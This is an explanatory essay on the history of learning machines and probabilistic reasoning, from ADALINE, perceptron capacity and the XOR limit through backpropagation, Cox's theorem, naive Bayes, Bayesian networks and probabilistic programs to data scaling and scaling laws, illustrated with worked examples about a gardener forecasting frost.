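A machine that gets its training patterns right may merely have memorised them. In 1964 Thomas Cover and R. J. Brown each showed, in their dissertations, that a linear threshold unit can on average absorb about two random patterns per weight when the correct answers are random too. For *N* patterns and *m* weights, the chance that some setting of the weights gets every answer right is

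[C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *m* − 1)] / 2^(*N* − 1)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The formula assumes that the patterns don't line up in special ways. Patterns made only of +1s and −1s often do, and the formula then gives an upper limit. Where the assumption holds, the chance is 1 as long as there are no more patterns than weights, and it is exactly one half when there are twice as many. With many weights it drops steeply around that point. ADALINE, with 17 weights, could therefore learn up to about 34 random patterns with random labels, which contain nothing to understand.

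This figure helps in judging early successes. McGahan and Treado simulated four ADALINEs side by side, each with a 7-by-7 grid of inputs, and trained them on fifty handwritten digits from five people. In one test the system classified all fifty correctly, but these were the same digits it had trained on. Each unit also had fifty weights, so almost any labelling of the digits might have been learnable. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the system could recognise handwriting.

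Other early applications were more convincing. Students at Stanford trained an ADALINE to balance a pendulum upright on a moving cart by letting it observe another controller. A group of ADALINEs read the air pressure in 48 regions of a weather map and predicted "fair" or "rain" for one place. McGahan and Treado report that the group's results were comparable with those of human forecasters.

Widrow and Lehr recommend a training set at least several times larger than the machine's capacity, which fits the rule of thumb from 1960. With fewer patterns, the examples don't fully determine the weights, so the machine's answers to new patterns depend partly on the weights' starting values.

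### The staircase light

Cover's formula also gives the fraction of two-input Boolean functions that one unit can compute. Two inputs make four patterns, and the unit has three weights, so the formula gives (1 + 3 + 3) / 8, or 7/8. There are 16 ways to label the four patterns yes or no, so the unit can produce 14 of them. These 14, which include AND and OR, are called linearly separable because a straight line can divide the yes patterns from the no patterns.

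One of the two exceptions is XOR, or exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A staircase light with a switch on each floor can work this way, with the light on when one switch is up and the other is down. Let up be +1 and down be −1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *w*₀. The light must be on for up–down and down–up, so *w*₀ + *w*₁ − *w*₂ and *w*₀ − *w*₁ + *w*₂ must both be above zero. Their sum is 2*w*₀, so *w*₀ must be positive. The light must be off for up–up and down–down, so *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ and *w*₀ − *w*₁ − *w*₂ must both be below zero. Their sum is also 2*w*₀, so *w*₀ would have to be negative as well, and no weights can meet both conditions. The other exception is the same function with its true and false outputs swapped.

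With more inputs, the exceptions outnumber the separable functions. With three inputs, the patterns are the corners of a cube, and four of them can lie in one plane. Cover's formula assumes that this doesn't happen, so here it gives only an upper limit of 128 separable functions out of 256. McGahan and Treado list 104 for three inputs and 1,882 out of 65,536 for four. For six inputs, about 15 million out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions are separable, or roughly one in a trillion.

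Two units and an OR gate solve the reversed staircase problem, in which the light is on when the switches match. One unit outputs yes only if both switches are up, the other only if both are down, and the OR gate combines their outputs. Widrow's group built such networks in the early 1960s and called them MADALINE, for "many ADALINEs". A hardware version stored its 1,000 weights in memistors, which are resistors that an electric current can adjust.

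In MADALINE, only the units in the first layer could learn, and fixed logic, such as an OR or a majority vote, combined their outputs. Suppose five units vote, three output no, and the correct answer is yes, so one of the three has to change. The training rule picked the one whose weighted sum was closest to zero, because that unit needed the smallest adjustment and changing it would least disturb what the network had already learned. This worked because the output logic was fixed and simple enough to calculate which votes would reverse the result. The group found no successful rule for networks with several layers of adjustable weights.

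### Minsky and Papert

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert examined what machines like Rosenblatt's can compute if the first layer is fixed and each unit in it receives input from only part of the picture. One task they considered was deciding whether a figure is in one piece.

Their argument for units that each see a small patch resembles the one about the staircase light. They drew a long figure whose left and right ends could each take two forms. The figure was in one piece if exactly one end had been changed, and in two pieces otherwise. For the machine to be right, changing either end alone must raise the weighted sum above the threshold. No unit's patch is big enough to include both ends, so if both ends change, the two increases add up and the sum is higher still. The machine then answers "one piece" when the figure is in two. More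 training can't help, because no weights would give the right answer in every case.

They proved related results for units that can take input from scattered points. For example, determining whether the number of black points is odd or even requires at least one unit connected to every point in the picture.

Widrow and Lehr answered that the limits of a single unit are partly a strength. A machine that can fit any set of labels learns nothing general from fitting one, while a machine with few options has to find some regularity. This is a good reply to the charge that single units are useless, but it doesn't help with a task such as the staircase light, where the right answer isn't among the unit's options. Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but they were wrong to suspect that machines with more layers would be no more fruitful.

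### Modems and echo cancellers

After failing to train networks with several layers, Widrow turned to signal processing, where one weighted sum was often enough. A telephone line smears each pulse of data into its neighbours. An equaliser in the receiving modem undoes much of this smearing by taking a weighted sum of the last several measurements of the signal. The correct weights differ from line to line, and the modem can use the LMS rule to find them during the call.

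The receiver has no list of correct answers to train its equaliser on, because the correct answers are the data being sent. Robert Lucky of Bell Labs solved this by using the equaliser's own yes-or-no decisions as the answers. Most of these decisions are right even before training, so on average the weights improve, and the decisions improve with them. Widrow and Winter, in *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, estimated in 1988 that a modem with such an equaliser could send about four times as much data over the same line with the same reliability. They described the modem's weighted sum and threshold as a single ADALINE.

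Telephone companies used the same rule to cancel echoes on long-distance calls. Doctors could use it to listen to a baby's heart before birth. Electrodes on the mother's abdomen pick up both heartbeats, while those on her chest pick up only hers. An adaptive filter learns how the chest signal appears at the abdomen and subtracts it, leaving the baby's heartbeat. According to the Franklin Institute's *Bernard Widrow*, written for a medal he received in 2001, every high-speed modem uses a filter based on the LMS rule. Stanford Engineering also lists mobile phones and the early internet among the rule's uses.

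These were large commercial successes for continuous weights, but the problems suited a weighted sum unusually well because echoes and smeared pulses are, to a good approximation, sums of delayed copies of a signal. Widrow and Winter acknowledged that neural networks had not yet had a comparable commercial impact.

### Why smooth units could learn in layers

Training a network of several layers requires an error for every unit, but the examples supply the correct answer only for the output layer. If the output is wrong, any of the hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output layer, may have contributed to the mistake.

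Calculus can determine how much each weight contributed to the error if every unit responds smoothly. Units commonly pass the weighted sum *s* through the curve tanh(*s*), which rises gradually from −1 to +1 and has the slope 1 − tanh²(*s*). For example, a tiny network might send an input of 1 through a weight of 0.5 to a hidden unit, whose output is multiplied by a weight of 1 to give the answer. The hidden unit and the network both produce tanh(0.5), or 0.462. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.538.

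Each unit of increase in the output weight raises the answer by 0.462, the value that weight multiplies. The hidden weight's effect is the product of the effects along its path: the input (1), the slope of the curve (1 − 0.462² = 0.786) and the output weight (1), which gives 0.786. Moving each weight by a tenth of the error times its effect raises the output weight to 1.025 and the hidden weight to 0.542. The network's answer becomes 0.507, and the error drops from 0.538 to 0.493.

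This method is called backpropagation because the calculation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. Where a hidden unit feeds several others, the calculation adds up its effects along all the paths. One backward pass gives the effect of every weight in the network on the error.

A unit with a hard threshold would produce +1 whether the weight was 0.5 or 0.542. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the slope doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

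In *Madaline Rule II*, Winter and Widrow tried to train layers of threshold units without using slopes. Their program flipped the output of the hidden unit whose sum was closest to zero, and kept the change if it reduced the number of wrong network outputs. If no single flip helped, it tried pairs and then larger groups. With 20 hidden units there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the search faces the same combinatorial explosion as symbolic AI. In tests on 16-bit patterns, the network generalised usefully after training on about one per cent of the 65,536 possible patterns, but the program rarely learned its training set perfectly and sometimes got stuck.

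A two-layer threshold network with enough units can represent any Boolean function, using ANDs in the first layer and an OR in the second. But it gives training no gradient to follow. The case for continuous quantities here is therefore mainly about learning, and it would be weak if somebody could write down the correct settings. Smoothness doesn't guarantee success, because with smooth nonlinear units the squared error is not convex, and training can stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

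Widrow and Lehr think that researchers in the 1960s missed backpropagation largely because they worked almost exclusively with hard thresholds. Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks in 1971 and published it in his 1974 dissertation, which hardly anyone noticed. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. It became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams also rediscovered and clearly explained it in the mid-1980s.

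An early demonstration was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to read English aloud. English spelling has general rules and many exceptions, a combination that made symbolic programs hard to maintain. NETtalk took in seven characters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, with 80 units in its first layer and 26 in its second. After about 50 passes through a transcript of 1,024 words, it could pronounce text it had not seen before. It babbled at first, then picked up the general rules and applied them too widely, as children do, and later learned many of the exceptions. It did this without anyone writing down the rules or exceptions, though someone had transcribed the sound of every word in the training text.

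## The case for explicit probability

After training, the gardener's threshold unit produced a sum of 0.06 on a clear, still night and output "frost". The sum is not a probability of frost, and she cannot tell from the LMS rule how far to trust the output. Supporters of explicit probability want a machine to assign a probability to each conclusion and combine these numbers by fixed rules. They must also explain why those rules should be the laws of probability rather than some other arithmetic, such as that of MYCIN's certainty factors.

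### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox offered a reason in 1946, when he asked how degrees of belief must behave to extend Boolean logic to statements whose truth is uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) reduces his assumptions to three: degrees of belief are real numbers, they follow ordinary logic in cases of certainty, and different routes to the same conclusion give the same result.

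Specifically, Cox assumed that the degree of belief in NOT A depends only on the degree of belief in A, and that the degree of belief in A AND B depends only on the degree for A and the degree for B if A is true. For example, belief in a clear sky AND frost depends on how likely a clear sky is and how likely frost is if the sky is clear. He also assumed that the functions relating these degrees are twice differentiable.

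Now take three statements, A AND B AND C. A reasoner can combine A with B and then add C, or combine B with C and then add A. Both routes must give the same number, and Cox argued that a smooth function can manage this only if it is multiplication, perhaps on a different scale. His conclusion was that any such system is ordinary probability in disguise:

P(A AND B) = P(A) · P(B | A)

P(NOT A) = 1 − P(A)

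Here P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A is true. The disguise can be as simple as writing down the square of every probability, 0.64 in place of 0.8, in which case taking the square root recovers the usual number.

If every probability is 1 or 0, these laws become the truth tables of AND and NOT. A product is 1 only when both factors are 1, and subtracting from 1 swaps true and false. The rule "if there is frost, the lawn is white" becomes P(white | frost) = 1. In logic, frost then implies a white lawn and a green lawn rules out frost, but a white lawn implies nothing about frost. In probability, a white lawn is evidence of frost. If frost comes on 20 per cent of nights and the lawn is white on 28 per cent of mornings, a white lawn raises the chance of frost from 20 per cent to 0.2 / 0.28, or 71 per cent.

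### Halpern's twelve cases

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's proof in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011). He constructed an example with twelve possible cases in which degrees of belief meet Cox's assumptions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

He began with real probabilities and shifted a few of them by a tiny amount δ. Under ordinary multiplication, combining 3/5 with 5/19 gives 3/19, and so does combining 3/11 with 11/19. In his example, the first combination gives (3 − δ)/19 and the second still gives 3/19. The two results would have to agree if some chain of three statements had the degrees 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, because they would then be two ways of calculating the same degree. No such chain exists with only twelve cases, so the mismatch never produces a contradiction.

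Cox's proof needs chains with practically every combination of degrees, which requires infinitely many statements. Halpern pointed out that finite worlds are arguably what matters most in AI. He later found several sets of assumptions that do prove the theorem, but in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* he called them all "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". A defender can add another assumption, which seems reasonable, that sound rules should still work if somebody adds a long series of coin tosses to the twelve cases. The tosses would supply the missing chains.

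The smoothness condition also matters more than it appears to. Suppose a program gives A AND B the lower of their two degrees, much as MYCIN did with the conditions of a rule. The lowest of three numbers is the same whichever pair is compared first, so this method passes the consistency test. Cox's assumptions exclude it only because the function that takes the lower number has a kink, where it can't be differentiated.

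Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, lists objections to other assumptions. Glenn Shafer rejects, among other things, the idea that a single real number can express a degree of belief, and Mark Colyvan objects to assuming that every statement is either true or false. Van Horn then derives probability without assuming that plausibilities are numbers. He requires that logically equivalent statements be equally plausible, that defining a new term or adding irrelevant information does not change plausibilities, and that if one statement implies another but not the reverse, the first is less plausible.

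From these requirements he proves that the plausibility of A given X must behave like the number of cases in which A and X are both true divided by the number in which X is true. If the gardener knows only that the sky is clear OR it is windy, three of the four cases remain, and the sky is clear in two of them, so the probability of a clear sky is 2/3.

This avoids most of the objections to Cox, at least for finite problems. But it also shows how little logic supplies. If nothing in the premises connects one night with another, ten frosts in a row leave the chance of frost on the eleventh night at one half. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected this way of assigning probabilities. Van Horn leaves open whether premises can express every loose tendency that people know about. The laws determine how to combine probabilities, but people still have to find the probabilities to combine.

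### Sorting letters by counting words

The simplest source is a set of examples. Suppose a seed company has sorted 100 letters by hand into 60 orders and 40 complaints and counted how many contain each of three words.

| Word | Orders containing it | Complaints containing it |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 3 of 60 (0.05) | 20 of 40 (0.50) |
| packets | 30 of 60 (0.50) | 10 of 40 (0.25) |
| thanks | 36 of 60 (0.60) | 8 of 40 (0.20) |

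A new letter contains "refund" and "thanks" but not "packets". The company wants the probability of a complaint given these words, while the table gives the probability of each word given a complaint. Bayes' rule turns one into the other. The product law can be written in either order, as P(A) · P(B | A) or as P(B) · P(A | B), and so

P(category | words) = P(category) · P(words | category) / P(words)

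P(words | category) is still hard to estimate because it refers to the whole combination of words, and with thousands of possible words, almost every letter contains a combination that nobody has counted. Naive Bayes assumes that within each category the words occur independently of one another, so the probability of the combination is the product of the individual words' probabilities.

For an order, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.009, where 0.5 is the share of orders without "packets". For a complaint, it gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.03. P(words) is the same for both categories, so dividing 0.03 by the total, 0.039, gives a 77 per cent probability that the letter is a complaint.

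If no order had ever contained "refund", the product for orders would be zero for any letter with that word, whatever other words it contained. Programmers usually avoid this by adding two imaginary letters to the count, one with the word and one without, which would turn 0 of 60 into 1 of 62.

### The same unit, with different weights

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, and this turns naive Bayes into a linear threshold unit. Let *p* be the share of complaints that contain a word and *q* the share of orders that do. The word's weight is

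*w* = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The weights are 2.94 for "refund", −1.10 for "packets" and −1.79 for "thanks". A constant of 0.05 accounts for the proportions of the two categories and the effect of missing words. The new letter scores 0.05 + 2.94 − 1.79 = 1.20, which is above zero, so the unit classifies the letter as a complaint. Unlike ADALINE's sum, this score has a fixed meaning as the logarithm of the odds. The odds are therefore exp(1.20), or about 3.3 to 1, which is again a probability of 77 per cent.

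In *Linear Separation and Learning*, a chapter of their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1968) derived this result and compared the two ways of finding weights. The perceptron and ADALINE adjust their weights to correct errors, often over many passes through the examples, while naive Bayes calculates its weights from counts. Minsky and Papert noted that the perceptron depends mostly on examples near the edge of a category, while naive Bayes gives every example equal influence. If the independence assumption holds, no method that uses only these probabilities makes fewer errors than naive Bayes, even when no straight line separates the categories. They found it "astounding that this is achieved by a linear formula". Other weights may do better when the assumption fails, but Minsky and Papert knew of no practical way to find the best ones.

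A machine can also keep its counts up to date without storing any letters. In Minsky and Papert's version, each new letter changes the estimated share of letters with a word to

new estimate = (1 − *ε*) · old estimate + *ε* · (1 if the word is present, otherwise 0)

With *ε* = 0.1, the estimate mainly reflects the last ten or so letters, and for a word that appears in half of all letters, it typically varies by about 0.11 around the true value. With *ε* = 0.01, the variation falls to about 0.035, but the machine takes ten times as long to adjust to a change. ADALINE had the same trade-off between speed and precision.

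Minsky and Papert called independence "a most stringent condition" and gave an example in which assuming it makes the method fail. One feature is the toss of a coin. The other copies the toss if the object belongs to the first category and reverses it if the object belongs to the second. Each feature alone is as random as a fair coin toss and gets a weight of zero, though the two together identify the category with certainty. This is the same problem as the staircase light, and neither counting nor the LMS rule can solve it.

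### What a bell curve adds

Words are present or absent, but a temperature can take any value. The gardener could turn it into a yes-or-no feature by calling an evening cold if it is below 7 degrees at sunset. Or she could describe the temperatures before each kind of night with a bell curve, whose height at temperature *x* is

exp[−(*x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)] / (*σ*√(2π))

where *μ* is the average and *σ* measures the spread. Suppose sunset temperatures average 4 degrees before frost and 10 degrees before other nights, with a spread of 2 degrees in both cases, and that frost comes on a fifth of nights.

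At 6 degrees the frost curve is exp(1.5), or 4.5, times as high as the no-frost curve. The prior odds of frost are 1 to 4, so the new odds are 4.5 / 4 = 1.12, and the chance of frost is 53 per cent. The chance is 96 per cent at 4 degrees and 23 per cent at 6.9 degrees. The yes-or-no feature would give 78 per cent on all three evenings, because it records only whether the temperature is above or below 7 degrees.

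With equal spreads, the logarithm of the odds falls by 1.5 for every degree, so this too is a weighted sum. With unequal spreads, it also contains the square of the temperature. If the spread is 1 degree before frost and 3 degrees before other nights, the chance of frost is 85 per cent at 4 degrees but only 6 per cent at 0 degrees, because the narrow frost curve has almost vanished that far from its average and the wide curve has not. This forecast is absurd even though the arithmetic is correct, because real temperatures before frost don't follow that curve. Two numbers per category are enough to cover every possible temperature, including those the gardener has never recorded, but only if we assume a shape for the curve.

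### Maron's abstracts

In *Automatic indexing* (1961), M. E. Maron of Thompson Ramo-Wooldridge reported an early test of probabilistic sorting on real text. He worked with short summaries of computer publications, which people had sorted into 32 subject categories. He used 260 summaries to set up the system and kept 145 for testing.

Maron first removed common words such as "the", words that occurred fewer than three times, and words like "computer" that occur throughout this literature, which left about 1,000. He then listed how often each remaining word occurred in each category and picked by hand 90 clue words that were each concentrated in one category. The program calculated a summary's most probable category from the clue words it contained.

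The program chose the right category for 84.6 per cent of 247 summaries from the set-up group. Of the 145 new summaries, 20 contained no clue words and 40 contained only one. The program was right for 44 of the other 85, or 51.8 per cent. A random guess among 32 categories would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so the counts clearly carried information, but the drop from 84.6 per cent shows that much of the apparent accuracy was specific to the set-up group.

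The hand-picked words were probably part of the reason. Harold Borko and Myrna Bernick later repeated the experiment with 21 categories. With Maron's words, the Bayesian formula classified 79.6 per cent of the old summaries correctly and 45.5 per cent of the new ones. With 90 words chosen by frequency, it classified only 62.7 per cent of the old summaries correctly, but about 58 per cent of the new ones.

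### Right answers from a false assumption

Words in real text are far from independent. A letter that contains "refund" is more likely to also contain "money". Naive Bayes nevertheless became a standard method for text, and the seed company's letters show how it can work despite this dependence.

Suppose the program gains a fourth feature, "money back", which occurs in exactly the same letters as "refund". It adds no information, but naive Bayes counts it as new evidence. The estimated probability that a letter with "refund" and "thanks" is a complaint rises from 77 to 97 per cent. That confidence is unjustified, but the answer is still "complaint". The three original words can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the duplicate changes the answer for only one of them. A letter with none of the words was almost a tie, and its probability of being a complaint falls from 51 to 36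 per cent, so the program now classifies it as an order.

Pedro Domingos and Michael Pazzani made the general argument in 1997 that a classifier only needs to give the right category the highest probability, so its answers can all be correct even when its probabilities are badly wrong. They proved that naive Bayes can be the best possible classifier even when the features depend strongly on one another, and that it is the best possible for learning a plain AND or OR of features. In their tests on 28 datasets, it often beat programs that learned decision trees or rules. Their argument doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate, which is a problem for anyone who chose the method because it reports its confidence.

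Logistic regression trains the same weighted sum directly, adjusting the weights until its probabilities fit the known categories. With enough letters, it would share the weight of 2.94 between "refund" and "money back" and avoid counting the evidence twice. In 2001, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared it with naive Bayes. They showed that logistic regression is at least as accurate when data are unlimited, but that naive Bayes can approach its own best accuracy with far fewer examples. The number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Going from 1,000 features to a million would double the examples needed for naive Bayes and multiply those needed for logistic regression by a thousand.

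Their experiments on 15 datasets mostly fitted this pattern. Naive Bayes was often more accurate at first, and logistic regression overtook it as the number of examples grew. The few exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may not have had enough examples for logistic regression to overtake it. A false assumption can compensate for a lack of data, but it limits accuracy once data are plentiful.

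### Too many numbers

In 1960, Minsky explained in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that giving up independence altogether brings back the combinatorial explosion. A machine that allows for every possible dependence among yes-or-no properties needs a cell for each combination, which he called "completely impractical for large systems".

John McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes raised a different objection in 1969. They argued that people ordinarily lack the information to assign numerical probabilities, so a system that required such numbers couldn't represent what people know. They also found it unclear how to attach a probability to a statement about *all* things of some kind. Together with Minsky's count, these objections helped keep probability at the edge of AI research. According to Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s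 did not draw on statistics.

The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman answered in 1985 with a paper called *In Defense of Probability*. He thought his opponents had confused probability with frequency. Most everyday statements would have no probability if it had to be a proportion in a long series of trials. But if probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a statement, a program can start from a rough number and revise it. Halpern reports that Cheeseman later called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory".

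Cheeseman also argued that probability handles exceptions better than the special logics invented for them. In the case of the dropped cup, a program can assign a probability of 98 per cent to the cup landing on the floor, and a probability of zero if somebody catches it. The two probabilities don't contradict each other, because they rest on different evidence, and nobody has to list every exception before using the first. This is a strong reply on exceptions but a weaker one on McCarthy and Hayes's main point, since a program can always produce a number, but that number may still be a poor estimate.

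### Pearl's networks

In the 1980s, Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how to reduce the number of probabilities a model needs without assuming that all its variables are independent. In a Bayesian network, arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and they never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents.

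A yes-or-no variable with *k* parents needs 2*ᵏ* numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. In an ordered list of 24 such variables, the first can have no parents and the second can have at most one. If the second has one and the other 22 have two each, the total is 1 + 2 + 22 × 4 = 91.

| Assumption about 24 yes-or-no variables | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| None (a full table) | 16,777,215 |
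| At most three parents each | 175 |
| At most two parents each | 91 |
| Naive Bayes, with one category and 23 features | 47 |
| Complete independence | 24 |

The saving depends on each variable being directly influenced by only a few others. A variable with all 23 others as parents would need more than eight million numbers by itself.

Suppose the gardener's lawn is white if there was frost OR if a neighbour has spread lime, which happens on 10 per cent of days independently of the weather. The network has arrows from "frost" and "lime" to "white", and the probabilities for "white" are all 1 or 0, so Boolean OR is a special case of this kind of network. The chance of a white lawn is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and seeing one puts the chance of frost at 71 per cent, as before. If the gardener then learns that her neighbour spread lime, that fully explains the white lawn, and the chance of frost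 drops back to 20 per cent. A rule of the form "white lawn, therefore probably frost" can't make this correction, because it still applies whatever else she learns.

Pearl's book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* appeared in 1988. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, compared what it did for probability to what George Boole did for logic. He recalled that leading researchers from both the logical and the neural-network camps took up probability within a few years.

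They did not all adopt Pearl's kind of model. He expected human experts to supply the arrows, so that a system could justify a conclusion by pointing to a chain of meaningful causes. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been building speech recognisers since the 1970s using the probabilities that one word follows another. The group estimated these probabilities by counting word sequences in text, and its best source was 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case against IBM. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Such a model can't justify its output by pointing to causes, and Pearl has dismissed its modern successors as "just fitting a curve to data".

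### Programs that report their own uncertainty

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that also makes random choices. Its loops can create as many variables as a situation calls for, whereas a Bayesian network has a fixed list. This partly answers McCarthy and Hayes's objection about statements that cover all things of a kind. The programmer describes how the data might have come about, and general-purpose software infers the probable values of the unknowns from the real data. Stan and PyMC are two widely used such systems.

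For the gardener, such a program might draw the unknown chance of frost on clear, still nights at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then use that chance to simulate whether each night has frost. If her diary records frost on four of five such nights, the program's forecast for the next one is 71 per cent. With frost on 40 of 50 nights, it is 79 per cent. The forecasts are similar, but the program also reports how uncertain the underlying chance is. There is a 95 per cent probability that it lies between 36 and 96 per cent after five nights, and between 67 and 89 per cent after fifty. One more night, without frost, would lower the first forecast from 71 to 63 per cent, but the second only from 79 to 77.

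This partly answers the objection that a single number can't show whether doubt comes from ignorance or from evidence. A doctor or an engineer who can tell the difference might, for example, collect more data before making an expensive choice.

Working backwards from the diary takes the most computation. The simplest method runs the program over and over and keeps the runs that reproduce the diary. For fifty nights, only about one run in 520 billion would match the real sequence on every night. Practical systems use much better methods, which move gradually towards probable values or approximate the answer with a simpler distribution, but these can be slow and can miss some possibilities. Pearl's own method is fast on networks in which no two variables are linked by more than one path. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference on networks in general is NP-hard, so an exact method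 that was fast on all of them would settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

The reported range is also reliable only if the program's assumptions are correct. The gardener's program uses the same chance of frost for every year. If the climate is warming, the range of 67 to 89 per cent will be too narrow or in the wrong place, and more diary entries will make it narrower still.

Explicit probabilistic inference requires someone to write a good model, and many people who know a subject well can't. The computer scientist Justin Domke tried to remove this obstacle in *Large Language Bayes* (2025). In his method, a language model turns an informal description of a problem into many different probabilistic programs. Software runs inference on each program and averages the results, giving more weight to programs that account better for the data. In Domke's experiments, this produced sensible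 predictions without anyone writing a formal model. However, the computation needed for inference grows with the number of programs, and the average can include only the structures that the language model proposed.

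## The case for scaling data and compute

Fred Jelinek's group at IBM did not need anyone to write down a model of English. IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new markets for its mainframes, according to Communications of the ACM. Most AI researchers then believed that a program had to know about the world before it could make sense of a sentence. Jelinek's programs had no such knowledge. They looked for the words that were most probable given the recording, which by Bayes' rule are the words that maximise

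P(recording | words) · P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how common that sequence of words is. "Sow carrots" and "sew carrots" sound the same, so the first factor is the same for both. If the training text contains "sow carrots" thirty times and "sew carrots" once, the second factor is 30 times larger for "sow carrots".

The mathematical core was a hidden Markov model, which treats the words as a hidden sequence that produces the recording. In its simplest form, each word depends only on the one before it, which keeps the search manageable. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word sentences, but a program that stores only the most likely sequence ending in each word at each position needs about 225 million comparisons to find the most likely sentence.

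Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. IBM extended the method to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream language processing. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks called the approach "big data, small program".

### More text or a better method

A researcher using word counts on a fixed budget has to choose between improving the method and collecting more text. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research studied this choice in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Their task was to use the surrounding words to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". The task needs no hand-labelled examples because well-edited text already contains the right answers.

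Researchers at the time usually trained on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained four kinds of learner, including a perceptron and naive Bayes, on up to a billion. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in text and was still rising for every method at the end. Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how it divided its money between algorithms and data. However, their evidence came from one narrow task for which correct examples cost almost nothing.

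In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people produce transcripts and translations every day for their own purposes. Those tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic, but the examples already exist, so researchers don't have to pay people to create them. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of misspellings and broken sentences, but they thought its size, a million times that of the carefully edited Brown Corpus, more than made up for the errors.

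A program by James Hays and Alexei Efros removes an unwanted object from a photograph and fills the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from such cases in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that make use of growing computation have won in the long run, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computation seems roughly fixed, so building in human knowledge looks like the only way forward. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method with far more computation overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

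Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning were the two kinds of method that scaled in all four. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write in by hand, and that researchers should build only the methods that can discover those contents.

Success is easy to score in all four fields. The winning programs also still used some human knowledge, since chess experts helped design how IBM's Deep Blue judged positions. The history supports Sutton's advice about where to expect gains over decades, but researchers can't use it to work out how much computation a given problem will need.

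### The scaling hypothesis

The stronger claim that scaling up a model can give it new abilities became popular after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was close to GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many. GPT-3 could do tasks it hadn't been trained for, such as unscrambling anagrams, after seeing a few examples in its input and without any change to its weights.

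*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, took GPT-3 as evidence that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a very large scale. In Branwen's explanation, small networks with little data learn superficial patterns first, because these are the easiest to represent. But there are 8.1 billion ways to add two five-digit numbers, and a network would need an enormous number of weights to memorise every sum. With enough varied examples, the simplest way to predict the answers is to do the addition. Likewise, a network trained on text containing thousands of different tasks may do best by learning how to pick up a task from examples.

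Branwen admitted that researchers still debated why large networks generalise so well, so this part of the argument was conjecture. Branwen forecast that models with trillions of weights would be possible and useful, as Kimi K3 and others have since shown. Branwen also wrongly thought an "arms race" over scale was unlikely.

### How a scaling law works

Scaling attracted money partly because researchers could predict its results. A scaling law relates a model's loss to its number of weights, the amount of data or the compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) counts such laws among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. Researchers train a series of small models, plot each one's loss against its size on logarithmic axes, and draw a straight line through the points. They then extend the line to predict the loss of a larger model before training it.

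Suppose a model with 10 million weights reaches a loss of 4.00, and one with 100 million reaches 3.36. Multiplying the weights by ten has multiplied the loss by 0.84. If the line stays straight, a billion weights will give 3.36 × 0.84, or 2.82. A straight line of this kind is a power law,

*L* = (*k* / *N*)^*α*

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *k* a constant. The exponent *α* sets the slope, and here it is 0.076.

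Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found such lines in 2017 for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error was proportional to the amount of data raised to a power between -0.07 and -0.35, depending on the task. In Widrow and Hoff's 1960 formula, the power for excess error is -1, so doubling the number of patterns halves it. Better network designs in the Baidu experiments lowered the whole line but did not seem to make it steeper.

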